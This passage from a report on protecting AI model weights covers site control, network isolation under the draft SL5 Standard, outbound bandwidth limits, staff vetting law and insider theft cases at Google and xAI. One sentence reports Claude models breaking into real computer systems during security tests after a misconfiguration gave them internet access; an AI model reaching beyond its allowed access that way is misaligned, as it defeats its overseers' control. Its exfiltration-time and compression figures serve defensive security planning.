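None of these deals puts Anthropic in the table's last column. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 and had signed about $321.4 billion in leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub.

Anthropic's stated reasons for Anthropic Direct are a little closer to security than the earlier ones. Forlini reports that it wants to depend less on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with it, and that it expects "long-term economic advantages". According to the prospectus, these companies could put their own computing needs first, and could also "gain insight" into Anthropic's business and use it to compete. The second concern is about what a supplier can learn from a customer's orders, a much smaller loss than stolen weights. Still, a lab that worries about a rival seeing its orders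 has at least as much reason to worry about the rival's administrators.

The public evidence on these deals doesn't support the idea that Anthropic or OpenAI is moving into its own sites to reduce the number of people it must trust. A lab negotiating for electricity by a certain date has less room to insist on choosing the guards. A site leased for its capacity may still be more secure than a cloud, and the contracts may include strict unpublished rules.

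### Why every copy of the weights counts

So far the table has dealt with one site at a time, but a thief needs only one copy of the weights and can take it from anywhere. The list for a model must therefore include everyone who could reach any copy. If a model is at *n* sites, and Pₖ is the set of trusted parties at site *k*, the full list is the union of these sets:

P₁ ∪ P₂ ∪ … ∪ Pₙ

People leave this list only when they can no longer reach a copy at any site. If a lab serves a model from three clouds and then opens its own site, the list gets longer, because the new site's guards, technicians and suppliers join it and nobody leaves. This is true even if the new site is far more secure than the clouds. The new site reduces the number of people the lab must trust only when the lab takes the model off a cloud, or uses the site for a model that would otherwise have gone to a cloud.

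Anthropic is staying with its cloud providers for now. It has committed to pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). It owes this money whether or not it uses the capacity, so moving a model out early would mean paying for idle machines. Anthropic has also agreed to buy up to $120.5 billion of computing capacity from SpaceX through 2029, as Forlini reports, and SpaceX owns the chips. If Anthropic puts weights on those machines, it must also trust the people who run them.

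The 2025 chip deal already combined the two approaches. According to Patel and colleagues, Anthropic agreed to rent 600,000 TPUs in Google's cloud in addition to the 400,000 for the Fluidstack sites. If Anthropic runs the same model on both groups of chips, Google's administrators and Fluidstack's technicians both stay on the list.

Anthropic has built software that decides which work runs on which chips across its cloud providers, and Forlini reports that this lowers costs and makes Anthropic less dependent on any one supplier. But a provider can only take over work for a model if it has a copy or can quickly get one, so being able to switch providers during a shortage adds to the people a lab must trust. The software also belongs on the list if it can send weights or instructions to several providers, because a thief who took it over could choose the site that was easiest to steal from.

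A lab can avoid much of this by hosting different models in different places. If a model still in training, or one that only the lab's own staff use, stays at a single site, the lab has to trust only the people on that site's list with that model. This could help a lot if the unreleased model is the lab's most capable. The benefit shrinks as soon as the lab releases the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, because people at those companies join the list for that model. A lab could also keep its best model at its own sites permanently and let the clouds serve weaker ones, but it would lose customers who want to buy the best model through their usual cloud.

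Someone judging a particular site should therefore ask which models will have all their copies there. Copies include backups, versions saved during training, and compressed versions made to run a model more cheaply. When a lab leaves a cloud, the provider's people come off the list only after the lab has deleted every copy there or, for encrypted copies, destroyed the keys. Neither step helps if someone has already taken a usable copy.

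## Network isolation a lab can impose at a site it controls

A lab that controls a site also controls its network. An administrator in another city can copy the weights only if a connection links them to the servers and can carry a huge file without anyone noticing. By cutting that connection or limiting its capacity, the lab can remove many people at once from the list of those it must trust with the weights.

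### What the controller of a site can decide

The most basic decision is whether the site connects to anything outside. An ordinary data center reaches the internet through firewalls, which block traffic according to rules. A stricter one has only private lines to a few known places, and an air-gapped one has no connection to any outside network. Any site with an outside connection can be misconfigured to allow more access than intended. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests, because a misconfiguration in another company's test environment had given them internet access. An air-gapped site has no outside connection to misconfigure, although someone could still add one.

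A lab that controls the site also decides who runs the management plane and from where. The management plane often has its own network, so that administrators can repair a server when the main network is down. If that second network connects to the operator's offices, the site isn't isolated, however carefully the lab secures the main one. The lab can confine the management plane to the building. Administrators then have to work on site, passing guards and cameras to get in, and those who can't enter can no longer reach the servers directly.

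A lab can also limit what code runs near the weights by setting its servers to refuse any program without an approved digital signature. A thief with a stolen login could then start a session but couldn't run an unapproved copying program, and would have to misuse an approved one.

Finally, the lab can limit outbound bandwidth. The limit has to cover every route out of the site, including the management plane's network, because someone could otherwise bypass it by sending the weights over an unrestricted repair line.

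### The SL5 Standard

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) give a detailed public design for such a site in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft written for the SL5 Task Force. The Task Force is a nonprofit effort, founded in March 2025, that wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. About 100 people work on the technical side, including security engineers from the labs, government specialists and people from data center companies. The draft's acknowledgments include the security chiefs of OpenAI and Fluidstack and Anthropic's Jason Clinton, who don't necessarily endorse all of it.

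The standard is voluntary and still a preliminary draft (version 0.1, March 2026). It covers only measures that take years to arrange, such as those involving buildings and chips, and supplements a general catalogue of security controls from NIST, the American standards agency. Several important numbers are still missing, including the bandwidth limit.

Thiergart and colleagues propose a design for a lab whose AI is close to doing AI research by itself. They argue that more and more of such a model's value comes from its use inside the lab, so the lab can do without public access to it. Their design puts one network inside another. The outer one, the SL5 Network, has no connection to any outside network. It can link several data centers and offices, and researchers do most of their work on it. Inside it are "weight enclaves", which hold the protected weights and every system that needs direct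 access to them. Each enclave sits in a single facility, and no network may connect one enclave directly to another.

Suppose a researcher wants to try a new way of fine-tuning a protected model. The researcher writes the code on the outer network and can experiment there with less sensitive models. The code must be tested and signed before it can touch the protected weights. The chips in the enclave check the signature and run only signed code. Hardware limits how fast results can leave the enclave, so the researcher gets a summary or scores instead of the full output. Nobody can type commands into a live programming session inside the enclave.

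Traffic between facilities on the outer network passes through at least two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, so a flaw or hidden weakness in one device doesn't expose the traffic. This puts two suppliers on the list instead of one, but neither could read the traffic without getting past the other's device. Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether even this can protect a long-distance line against a powerful state.

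Data also has to come into the site, and an air gap doesn't make that data safe. The draft requires labs to hold all outside data in a separate staging area, screen it for content designed to corrupt or manipulate a model, and have people review anything flagged. According to the draft, even the best available screening can't stop a sophisticated attacker. A thief might therefore get malicious instructions into the site inside an approved file, though getting the weights out would still be hard.

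The building requirements come mostly from the rules for rooms where American intelligence agencies handle secrets. Everything on the SL5 Network must be inside a "red zone" with continuous walls, floor and ceiling, and no windows unless safety codes require them. People enter through a small space between two interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind someone else. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are banned. Motion detectors cover the inside, and metal shielding keeps the computers' radio emissions from leaking.

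The racks that process protected weights need their own shielding, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled whether the racks need that much shielding, or whether an enclave should be a rack, a room or a whole building. They also ask whether certification by the lab's own security chief or site manager gives meaningful assurance.

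Besides its network measures, the design includes a five-tier scheme for vetting staff and requirements for AI chips that current products do not fully meet.

### RAND's design for sites that only run models

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes a narrower kind of SL5 site that would run trained models but not train them. The design divides the site into strictly separate parts and connects them with data diodes, which let data pass in one direction only. A simple diode is an optical fiber with a light source at one end and only a detector at the other. Engineers would use mathematical proofs to check that the procedures for passing data between parts work as specified.

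A site that serves a model to users must both receive and send data, so it would need at least two one-way links, one in and one out. No software can make the inward link send data out, so the lab has fewer exits to watch. The outward link can still carry stolen weights one piece at a time, so it needs a speed limit or some check on what passes through.

RAND believes such sites can be built now with proven technology, although in 2024 it judged that no one could achieve SL5. The two views are compatible because the new design gives up much of what an ordinary data center does. It has limited connections and fixed software, and few people may enter. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that these restrictions make it unsuitable for most other uses.

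Comer and Young (2026) made similar choices in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a set of slides from that March. Comer works at RAND. They listed the steps an AI data center has to perform, cut every step and feature it could do without, and worked out what constraints the rest needed. The resulting design runs intermittently, tolerates delays, has fixed software and no networking, and keeps as few people on site as possible. They think adding controls to a general-purpose data center "has limited upside".

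If they are right, removing functions may reduce the number of parties a lab must trust more than changing the operator would. Software that rarely changes doesn't need a deployment tool with power over thousands of servers. A lab that takes over an existing cloud hall inherits functions that somebody has to administer.

### How long the weights take to leave

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper mainly about compressing text, explains that limiting a data center's outbound bandwidth also limits how much anyone can steal. If only 10 gigabytes leave, nobody can have stolen more than that, whatever method they used. This is true even if the thief controls every server behind the limit.

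A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. The time to send it is the number of bits divided by the speed of the line. The last column is based on a tenth of the full size, which RAND advises labs to assume is enough for a thief.

| Outbound speed | Full copy (1 TB) | A tenth of the size (100 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes | 80 seconds |
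| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 9 days |
| 400 kilobytes an hour (RAND's example) | 285 years | 29 years |

At 10 gigabits a second, a thief could finish copying the weights before anyone read the first alarm. At 1 megabit a second, the theft's success would depend on whether the lab noticed it within a few weeks. The rate in RAND's example is about 1,100 times slower than 1 megabit a second, which would protect the weights even if the lab never detected the theft.

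Compression matters most in the middle of this range. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that thieves could shrink weights by 16 to 100 times before sending them. Those figures are for weights stored at two bytes per parameter. The model in the table uses one byte per parameter, so it would shrink by 8 to 50 times. An 8-fold reduction would cut the 93 days to about 12 days.

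If the lab has a constant chance *p* of noticing the theft on any day, a thief who needs *T* days has a (1 − *p*)ᵀ chance of finishing. If *p* is 5 percent, a thief who needs 93 days succeeds less than 1 percent of the time, and one who needs 12 days succeeds about 54 percent of the time.

### What a limit on outbound data does not stop

A person can copy the weights to a portable drive and carry it out. Drives that hold more than a terabyte fit in a pocket, and the copying can take less than an hour. Brown and colleagues exclude this route from their analysis by assuming that the thief isn't physically at the site, but it may be the most important route for a lab worried about technicians. The lab can defend against it by using servers that refuse unknown devices, searching people at the exit, and requiring a second person in the room.

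The SL5 design creates a legitimate reason to carry drives out, because any transfer too large for an enclave's exit has to travel on encrypted physical media. A courier can read the drive only by working with someone who has the key.

Small secrets can also get out under a rate limit. A typical decryption key is 32 bytes, so even RAND's example limit would let it out in under a second. If a thief already has an encrypted copy of the weights, from a stolen disk or a backup at another site, the key is all they need to decrypt it. Research ideas and the model's answers are small too, and a rival could use the answers to train its own model.

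The limit also can't protect copies of the weights stored outside the network it covers. Thiergart said in a 2025 talk that labs sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own machines, including laptops, though they were likely to scale this back.

### What isolation costs

A bandwidth limit strict enough to prevent theft of the weights also rules out the usual ways of training one model across several sites. The sites have to keep exchanging gradients (the corrections that training makes to the weights), and a full set of gradients is about as large as the model. On a line that needs 93 days to send the weights, one uncompressed exchange would also take about 93 days. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a connection that takes 10 hours to send gradients may be slow enough to discourage training across groups of chips, but it would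 be far too fast to prevent theft.

Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites could instead exchange drives once a day during some kinds of training. Otherwise a lab would have to fit the whole training run into one facility. The choice of site would then matter more, because the lab would need a single place with enough electricity, and there may be few operators or landlords who can offer one.

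Researchers lose much of their direct access. They often work by running a few lines of code, looking at the result and changing something, but in an enclave each change needs testing and a signature first. People who study a model's internal workings would probably suffer most, because they need the weights themselves and produce large amounts of data that can't leave quickly. The design lets labs put the analysis tools inside the enclave and send out only the findings. Researchers also have to work from a red zone, which rules out working from home or keeping a phone on the desk.

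Isolation also creates new trusted jobs, because someone has to screen incoming data, sign code and carry drives. These people replace some of the remote staff whom the air gap removed, and several of them would be closer to the weights than those staff were.

The largest drawback of network isolation is that a model serving customers can't be cut off from the outside world. The SL5 Network contains nothing that the public can reach, so it suits a model that only the lab uses. A site with a strict limit on outbound data could serve customers, but relatively few. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user generates ten pages of text a day, or 5,000 words, which is 30 kilobytes at about six bytes a word. At that rate, a limit of 1 megabit a second would serve 360,000 people, and RAND's example limit would serve 320. A service with 100 million such users would send out 3 terabytes a day,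 three times the size of the model, not counting images or audio.

Text compresses better than weights do, which helps the defender. In tests on real chatbot conversations, *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* halved the size of compressed text by using language models specialized in the topic of each conversation. A site that compressed its answers this way could serve the same customers with a stricter limit on outgoing data.

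The paper also tests a much stricter limit, under which a powerful model only answers yes-or-no questions from a weaker model outside. With ten such answers from Claude Opus, the smaller Claude Haiku corrected between 7 and 38 percent of its failures on three hard tests, counting only problems that Opus could solve. But Haiku did almost as well when it answered its own questions. Opus also had the correct solution, which it wouldn't have in real use. For now, this method is a poor substitute for letting customers use the stronger model.

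### What a tenant could get by contract

A lab can start limiting outbound data before it has its own site. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced preliminary limits and expected them to become low enough over time to make an unnoticed theft very difficult. Setting the limits also helped Anthropic by forcing it to learn what data was leaving its systems and why. By August 2026 the limits were among the ten controls in its risk report, along with separated networks and a list of approved programs. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which, according to ai.rud.is, so an outsider can't tell how strict the limits are or whether they apply everywhere.

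A tenant with a dedicated cluster, whose machines no other customer uses, could ask for much more. The table separates what the lab could arrange as a tenant from what depends on wider control.

| Measure | What a tenant could arrange | What needs wider control |
|---|---|---|
| No outside connection | A contract that forbids outside lines to the cluster | Keeping the management plane inside the building |
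| Encrypted links between sites | The lab's own encryption devices at both ends | Keeping the operator's staff away from the devices |
| Signed code only | Signature checks on the lab's own programs | Applying the same rule to firmware and startup software |
| Outbound bandwidth limit | A limiting device on the cluster's main line | Making sure that no other line goes around it |
| Searches for storage devices | Guards at the door of the cluster's hall | Control of shared exits and loading docks |
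| Shielding and solid walls | Design rights, if the lab signs before construction | Changes to a finished building |

Most of the hard cases depend on who controls the management plane, the systems used to administer servers and switches. An operator that can replace a server's startup software can also turn off the signature checks that run on top of it. If it also administers the network switches, it can change a network limit that the lab set in software. The SL5 design therefore puts the limit in hardware, so an administrator would have to visit the device to change it. At a rented site, the lab would also want that device in a room that the operator's staff can't enter alone.

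An operator could agree to manage the cluster only from inside the building, but this might be expensive because operators save money by having one remote team look after many sites, and this cluster would need its own team. The lab would pay for almost everything it would need to run the machines itself, while still relying on another company's employees. A lab that wants an air gap therefore has a good reason to take over the management plane too.

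A lab that signs a lease early has less reason to buy the building, because it can negotiate for shielding and solid walls before construction, when they are much easier to include than to add later. OpenAI negotiated control of the design at its site in Texas. Ownership helps most when a site has other tenants, because one customer can't easily require searches of everyone who uses a shared exit.

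As part of the SL5 design, Thiergart and colleagues also want labs to write security requirements into their purchase contracts and have suppliers pass them on to subcontractors. These terms let the lab hold someone responsible, but they don't physically prevent an administrator from breaking them.

The tenant also has to specify each measure, since an operator's existing security certificates may not cover it. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) treats sites that train the most advanced models as a distinct class of infrastructure, because they concentrate so much value and face threats from both capable states and sophisticated insiders. NIST's study of the gaps, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (July 2026), is also a first draft with only basic recommendations.

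## Vetting the people who work at the site

An air gap requires administrators to work on site, so the lab must decide whom to let near the servers and how closely to vet them. Running its own data center seems to give the lab a clear advantage, because it can make demands of its own staff that it couldn't make of another company's.

### What a lab can require and what it has to negotiate

| Measure | The lab's own staff | An operator's staff |
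|---|---|---|
| Background investigation | A condition of the job, within the law | The operator investigates, and may tell the lab only that the person passed |
| Interviews with the person and their references | The lab chooses the questions | Only if the operator and the person agree |
| Disclosure of foreign contacts | A standing duty, with dismissal for hiding them | The person tells the operator, which may not tell the lab |
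| Monitoring | Work accounts, devices and personnel records | Usually only what the person does on the lab's systems |
| Restrictions after employment | A term of the lab's own contract | A term between the operator and its employee |

As a customer, a lab can refuse anyone a badge and require background checks in the contract. Thiergart and colleagues recommend that labs vet the staff of outside hardware developers on the same scale as their own. But a lab has to take the operator's word for the results of the checks unless the contract lets it inspect the files. If the lab also directs the operator's hiring, the law may treat it as a joint employer, with an employer's duties toward those workers.

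Monitoring an operator's staff is harder for a lab to buy than background checks on them. The NIST guidance that Thiergart and colleagues build on recommends combining computer logs with personnel records, because disputes with coworkers and other signs of discontent often precede some kinds of insider crime. A lab can do this for its own technicians, but with an operator's technician it might see a login at 3 a.m. without knowing that the person had received a formal warning the day before.

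Leading labs already do some of this. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and that Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles that watch its own staff. Anthropic told the newspaper that it has strict vetting and monitors for insider risk. In its stock-market filing, it warned that people apply for jobs there under false identities, and that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure employees after they join. Checks at hiring can catch a false identity, but labs need later checks or monitoring to catch someone who is recruited after joining.

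### The SL5 Standard's five levels

The SL5 Standard has the most detailed public scheme for vetting a lab's staff. Under it, a lab assigns each position one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on what the person in that job can access.

| Level | Vetting | Duties and monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 (basic corporate access) | Disclosure form and baseline checks, repeated every 18 months | Secrecy agreement; consent to monitoring; periodic criminal checks and account audits |
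| SenL-2 | Much like SenL-1 | As SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Deeper checks | Adds reporting of foreign contacts and limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Adds verified interviews with the person and their references | Adds notice of travel and acceptance of the two-person rule |
| SenL-5 (custodians of the weights) | Interviews, with rescreening every 13 months | Adds special rules for custodians, restrictions after employment and intensive monitoring |

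The disclosure form is a "Private SF-86", named after the form on which applicants for American security clearances report their past addresses, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts and crimes. The lab checks the answers against sources that a private company may lawfully use. It also rescreens anyone who moves to a more sensitive job or whose behavior sets off an alert.

The difference between 18 and 13 months probably matters less than the interviews. A former colleague might mention a grudge or unexplained money that the applicant didn't admit on the form and that no database has recorded.

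Only people with SenL-5 vetting may enter a red zone, the hardened area around the SL5 Network, without an escort. Two authorized people must be present at all times, so the lab needs more staff. Everyone else, including vendors and SenL-4 employees, needs a SenL-5 holder with them throughout, and the lab must log everything they do.

If labs follow this rule literally, the lower vetting levels are of little use inside the site. Researchers have to work in the red zone, so a researcher with SenL-3 vetting would always need an escort there. The lab would have to put most of its researchers and facility engineers through top-level vetting or employ many escorts.

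The SL5 Task Force updated its draft standard on June 4, 2026 (*About the SL5 Task Force and this standard*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), but its documents still differ on which area the personnel requirements cover. The revised control in *Personnel Screening* covers people with unescorted access to weight enclaves, while *Security Architecture Overview* still requires SenL-5 for unescorted entry to the whole red zone, a much larger area.

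Escorts also need to understand what they are watching. ProPublica reported in July 2025 that Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain Pentagon cloud systems under the supervision of cleared Americans called "digital escorts", who often lacked the skill to judge the engineers' work. Microsoft then stopped using engineers in China for this work. Similarly, a custodian watching a chip maker's engineer run diagnostic software can stop the engineer from pocketing a drive but may not recognize a malicious firmware update.

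### What a private employer can't find out

In the March version of the standard, Thiergart and colleagues called private vetting "inherently limited". Government investigators can search intelligence and law-enforcement records that companies can't. Lying on the government's form is also a federal crime, while someone who lies on a lab's version mainly risks losing the job. A lab can't issue clearances itself. According to RAND, an applicant needs a government agency as sponsor and official duties that require classified information.

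In the United States, the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from requiring, or even suggesting, a lie-detector test. An employer may ask for one while investigating a specific loss, such as a theft, if it has reasonable grounds to suspect the employee. The Act still lets the federal government test the employees of many defense and intelligence contractors. A cloud administrator who works on an intelligence contract may therefore have taken a test that a lab couldn't lawfully ask its own administrators to take.

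This may not be much of a loss, because polygraphs are poor at screening. In 2003, the US National Research Council considered a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees that included 10 spies. Even on generous assumptions about its accuracy, a test set to catch eight of the spies would also flag about 1,600 innocent people.

Credit checks can reveal debts that make someone easier to bribe. Under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act, an employer needs the person's written consent and must show them the report before rejecting them because of it. Some states have stricter rules. California forbids most credit checks by employers but makes an exception for jobs with access to trade secrets. The exception probably covers an administrator who can read the weights, but less clearly covers a facility engineer, who has access to the room but not the files.

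Labs also can't simply hire only citizens. The Immigration and Nationality Act protects refugees, people granted asylum and many permanent residents from losing a job to a citizen because of their status, unless a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires a citizen. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act also bans discrimination by national origin. These rules can favor a cloud company whose classified contract requires citizens, because it may lawfully hire only citizens for that work, while a lab may not do so for its own reasons.

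California's rules are a particular problem because most leading labs have their headquarters there. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* describes a state law that applies when an employer orders a background report from an outside investigator. The employer must tell the applicant in writing what the inquiry covers, get written permission and let the applicant request a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, a nonprofit that works against economic espionage, told the Senate that this can keep companies from checking for foreign influence, because they don't want to give a suspected agent the assessment. A lab could avoid much of this law by investigating applicants itself, but it would then need its own investigators.

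California also voids most noncompete agreements, so a lab there can bind a departing custodian to secrecy but usually can't stop them from joining a rival. Many state rules depend on where a person works, so a lab may find it easier to investigate its technicians in Texas than its researchers in San Francisco. The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* still lists whether close monitoring is feasible in California and Illinois, and how to screen people who aren't US citizens to an equivalent standard. Illinois requires written consent before a company collects fingerprints or face scans, which many secure doors use.

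### Government help with vetting

The June revision of the SL5 Standard offers two ways to vet people at the highest levels. In a formal government partnership, agencies would investigate people and decide who passes, and the government's rules on reinvestigation would apply. The SL5 Task Force thinks this gives the strongest assurance but may need new legal authority. A lab could instead use the private five-level scheme, which it can start without permission. The revised control no longer includes the phrase "inherently limited", but the Task Force says that the scheme "would benefit greatly from government information-sharing", and it still lists whether private vetting is adequate as an open question.

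A day after the revision, President Trump gave the first route some support. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells defense, energy and intelligence officials to develop partnerships with "willing" companies within 120 days (by October 3). These partnerships "may include" help with "personnel vetting". The memorandum doesn't require any agency to vet anyone, and officials must carry it out within existing law, so California's rules still apply.

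If agencies do offer this help, a lab's own site may gain no advantage from it. The memorandum doesn't limit the partnerships to labs, and the partnerships may include work on data center security, so an operator might qualify as easily as a lab. Just Security suggests that agencies could keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation about access. This would avoid the problem of showing applicants their files, but the company would have to trust a judgment it couldn't check.

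*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (Nevo, 2025) proposes that two federal agencies develop screening for AI staff with access to sensitive systems, and says this might require exceptions to employment law. It cites nuclear regulation as a precedent. Private companies own most American nuclear plants, but federal rules require anyone with unescorted access to pass an FBI fingerprint check, a credit check and a psychological assessment. No comparable rule covers AI data centers. If Congress passed one, it would probably apply to everyone at a site regardless of employer, and the lab's advantage in vetting would shrink.

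### The dispute over foreign staff

A week after the memorandum, on June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department moved in the opposite direction by telling Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't screen its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide. It also cut off its own foreign employees' access to them. The department lifted the requirement on June 30.

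Just Security, citing The Information, reports that officials had earlier floated barring foreign employees at American labs from the most advanced models. Companies objected, and an executive order that June did not include the idea. A bar would reduce the number of people a lab must trust by many, but it would exclude them by nationality. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad.

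The concern behind the proposal is real, since a foreign government can threaten employees' relatives who live in its country. But it can also bribe or deceive a citizen. Just Security favors judging people by their contacts and conduct. Its model is a provision in American arms-export rules under which companies screen for regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, and business ties there. Most employees would only have their immigration status and government watch lists checked, while the few who could move raw weights would undergo something close to a clearance investigation.

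That approach fits a data center well if the lab vets people according to what they can access instead of their job titles. An administrator of the management plane may sound like maintenance staff but belongs with the few people who could move raw weights. The export rules could also apply to an operator's foreign staff if their work exposed them to controlled technology, and a lab may not know their nationalities.

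### Cleared staff at cloud companies

Amazon and Microsoft already run separate cloud regions, with cleared staff, for classified American government work. The *SL5 Control Catalog* starts from Impact Level 6, the Defense Department's standard for cloud providers that handle information classified as secret. An operator that meets this standard already has experience with secure sites, and an AI lab would have to gain that experience. The operator's cleared staff have also passed checks against government records, many of which the government continues to check automatically.

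A lab can't rent space in a classified region to serve a commercial model, because those regions are for the government and its contractors. It can sometimes pay for part of the same protection. Amazon's GovCloud, which US citizens administer from within the United States, accepts some private customers, but citizenship is a much weaker test than a clearance. A lab with its own hall at a larger site could ask the operator to assign cleared people to it. The operator would have to take them off government work, because it couldn't get clearances for new hires just because a private customer wanted them.

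Clearance investigators also assess whether someone will protect American secrets, rather than whether they will protect a lab's weights. A loyal American at Google or Microsoft could easily pass and still help their employer copy a competitor's model. A lab worried about this could ask its own applicants about ties to other AI companies and whether they think the weights should be public. It could also monitor how the people it hires use the systems that hold the weights.

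A lab's own vetting would therefore most likely be stricter than the operator's if the operator uses ordinary commercial staff and the lab does the interviews, rescreening and monitoring that the operator doesn't. Compared with an operator whose staff have security clearances, the lab would be better able to detect loyalty to a rival but less able to detect a foreign agent. The lab might also have fewer people to vet. Suppose the operator uses 100 cleared people and the lab could do the same work, with the same access, using 60 of its own. Since small risks roughly add up, the total risk of theft would be lower with the lab's staff only if each of them were less than about 1.7 times as likely to steal the weights as each of the operator's.

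These comparisons assume that the lab carries out the strict version. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* states that current best practice at leading AI organizations falls short of SL5. A new site adds pressure to hire quickly. The SL5 Standard allows people to start work before their vetting is complete if the lab adds other safeguards, and a lab that hires hundreds of people for an opening date may rely on this heavily. Many of them would then be installing servers, and able to tamper with the firmware, before the lab had checked their references. An established operator could do the same work with people it had vetted years earlier.

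## What recorded insider cases show about employees and outside staff

Past thefts offer some evidence on whether a lab's employees are less likely to steal the weights than a data center operator's staff, or easier to catch if they do. Two well-documented thefts of AI secrets involved the company's own engineers. Outside staff have also committed well-documented thefts, but the best-known ones involved customer records and government documents.

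### Engineers at Google and xAI

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. He worked on the software that runs Google's AI data centers, and his job gave him permission to read confidential documents about it. Between May 2022 and May 2023 he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024). The files described Google's AI chips and the software that combines thousands of them into a supercomputer. While still at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

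Google already had many of the protections a lab might want at its own site, including guards, badges, cameras and a policy of limiting sensitive documents to people whose work required them. Software logged file transfers and compared where employees badged in with where they logged in. Ding copied the files in a way that helped him avoid immediate detection, and a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office while Ding was in China.

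In December 2023, Google noticed a new upload by Ding within a week. He told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Three weeks later, Google learned that he had presented his company to investors in Beijing, searched his network history, and found the older uploads. The first was 19 months old by then, and Ding had a one-way ticket to Beijing for the following week.

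A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors hadn't proved that he meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026)). The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. That makes the 19 months more worrying, because a better-organized thief might have lasted longer.

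Each trade secret count carried up to ten years in prison. The judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

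Ding also counts as a cloud operator's employee, because his job included work on software that Google's cloud customers needed. The charges covered only Google's own secrets, so his case is an example of an employee stealing from his employer. But a lab that rents from Google relies on Google to catch dishonest engineers, and Google took 19 months to catch Ding.

xAI, the company Elon Musk founded to build the Grok models, has accused one of its first engineers of a similar theft. Xuechen Li joined in early 2024 and worked on components across all of xAI's technology. In xAI's *Complaint* (2025), the company alleged that he copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage on July 25, 2025, three days before he resigned. He had already accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI later alleged that he took all of Grok's source code, according to Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem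 in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a law firm's commentary on the dispute.

xAI discovered the copying 17 days afterward, in a routine review of logs from software meant to catch such transfers. Li had left ten days earlier, after certifying in writing that he had returned everything. By xAI's account, he then admitted the theft in a handwritten statement with his lawyer present.

Vetting might not have helped. xAI said it ran background checks on employees who might access its data, but a credit check wouldn't have flagged Li as easy to bribe, since he had a Stanford doctorate and had just received about $7 million for some of his xAI shares. xAI also said it limited access to Grok's code to a small group of engineers and executives, but Li was in that group. The company had its own large data center in Memphis. If xAI's account is right, controlling it made no difference, because the files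 left through an employee's laptop.

In September 2025, a court barred Li from working at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that its files had been deleted, and OpenAI withdrew its offer. Li said in court filings that the FBI had searched his home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued. He has invoked his right not to incriminate himself. There is no public sign of a verdict, a settlement or criminal charges.

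xAI also sued OpenAI, accusing it of encouraging Li and others to steal. The others included a second engineer, who allegedly copied source code, and a finance executive who allegedly took plans for expanding xAI's data centers. OpenAI said that the engineer had deleted the files before he started there. In June 2026 a judge dismissed the suit for the second time and didn't allow xAI to amend it again (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026)). Asking a new hire about past work, she held, is not the same as encouraging theft.

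Lawsuits like this one may reveal only some thefts. Beck Reed Riden point out that in California a company doesn't break trade secret law merely because a new employee still has a former employer's files. The former employer has to show that the company acquired, disclosed or used them, and it's very hard to tell from outside whether stolen code has shaped an AI model.

### Contractors at Coinbase and the NSA

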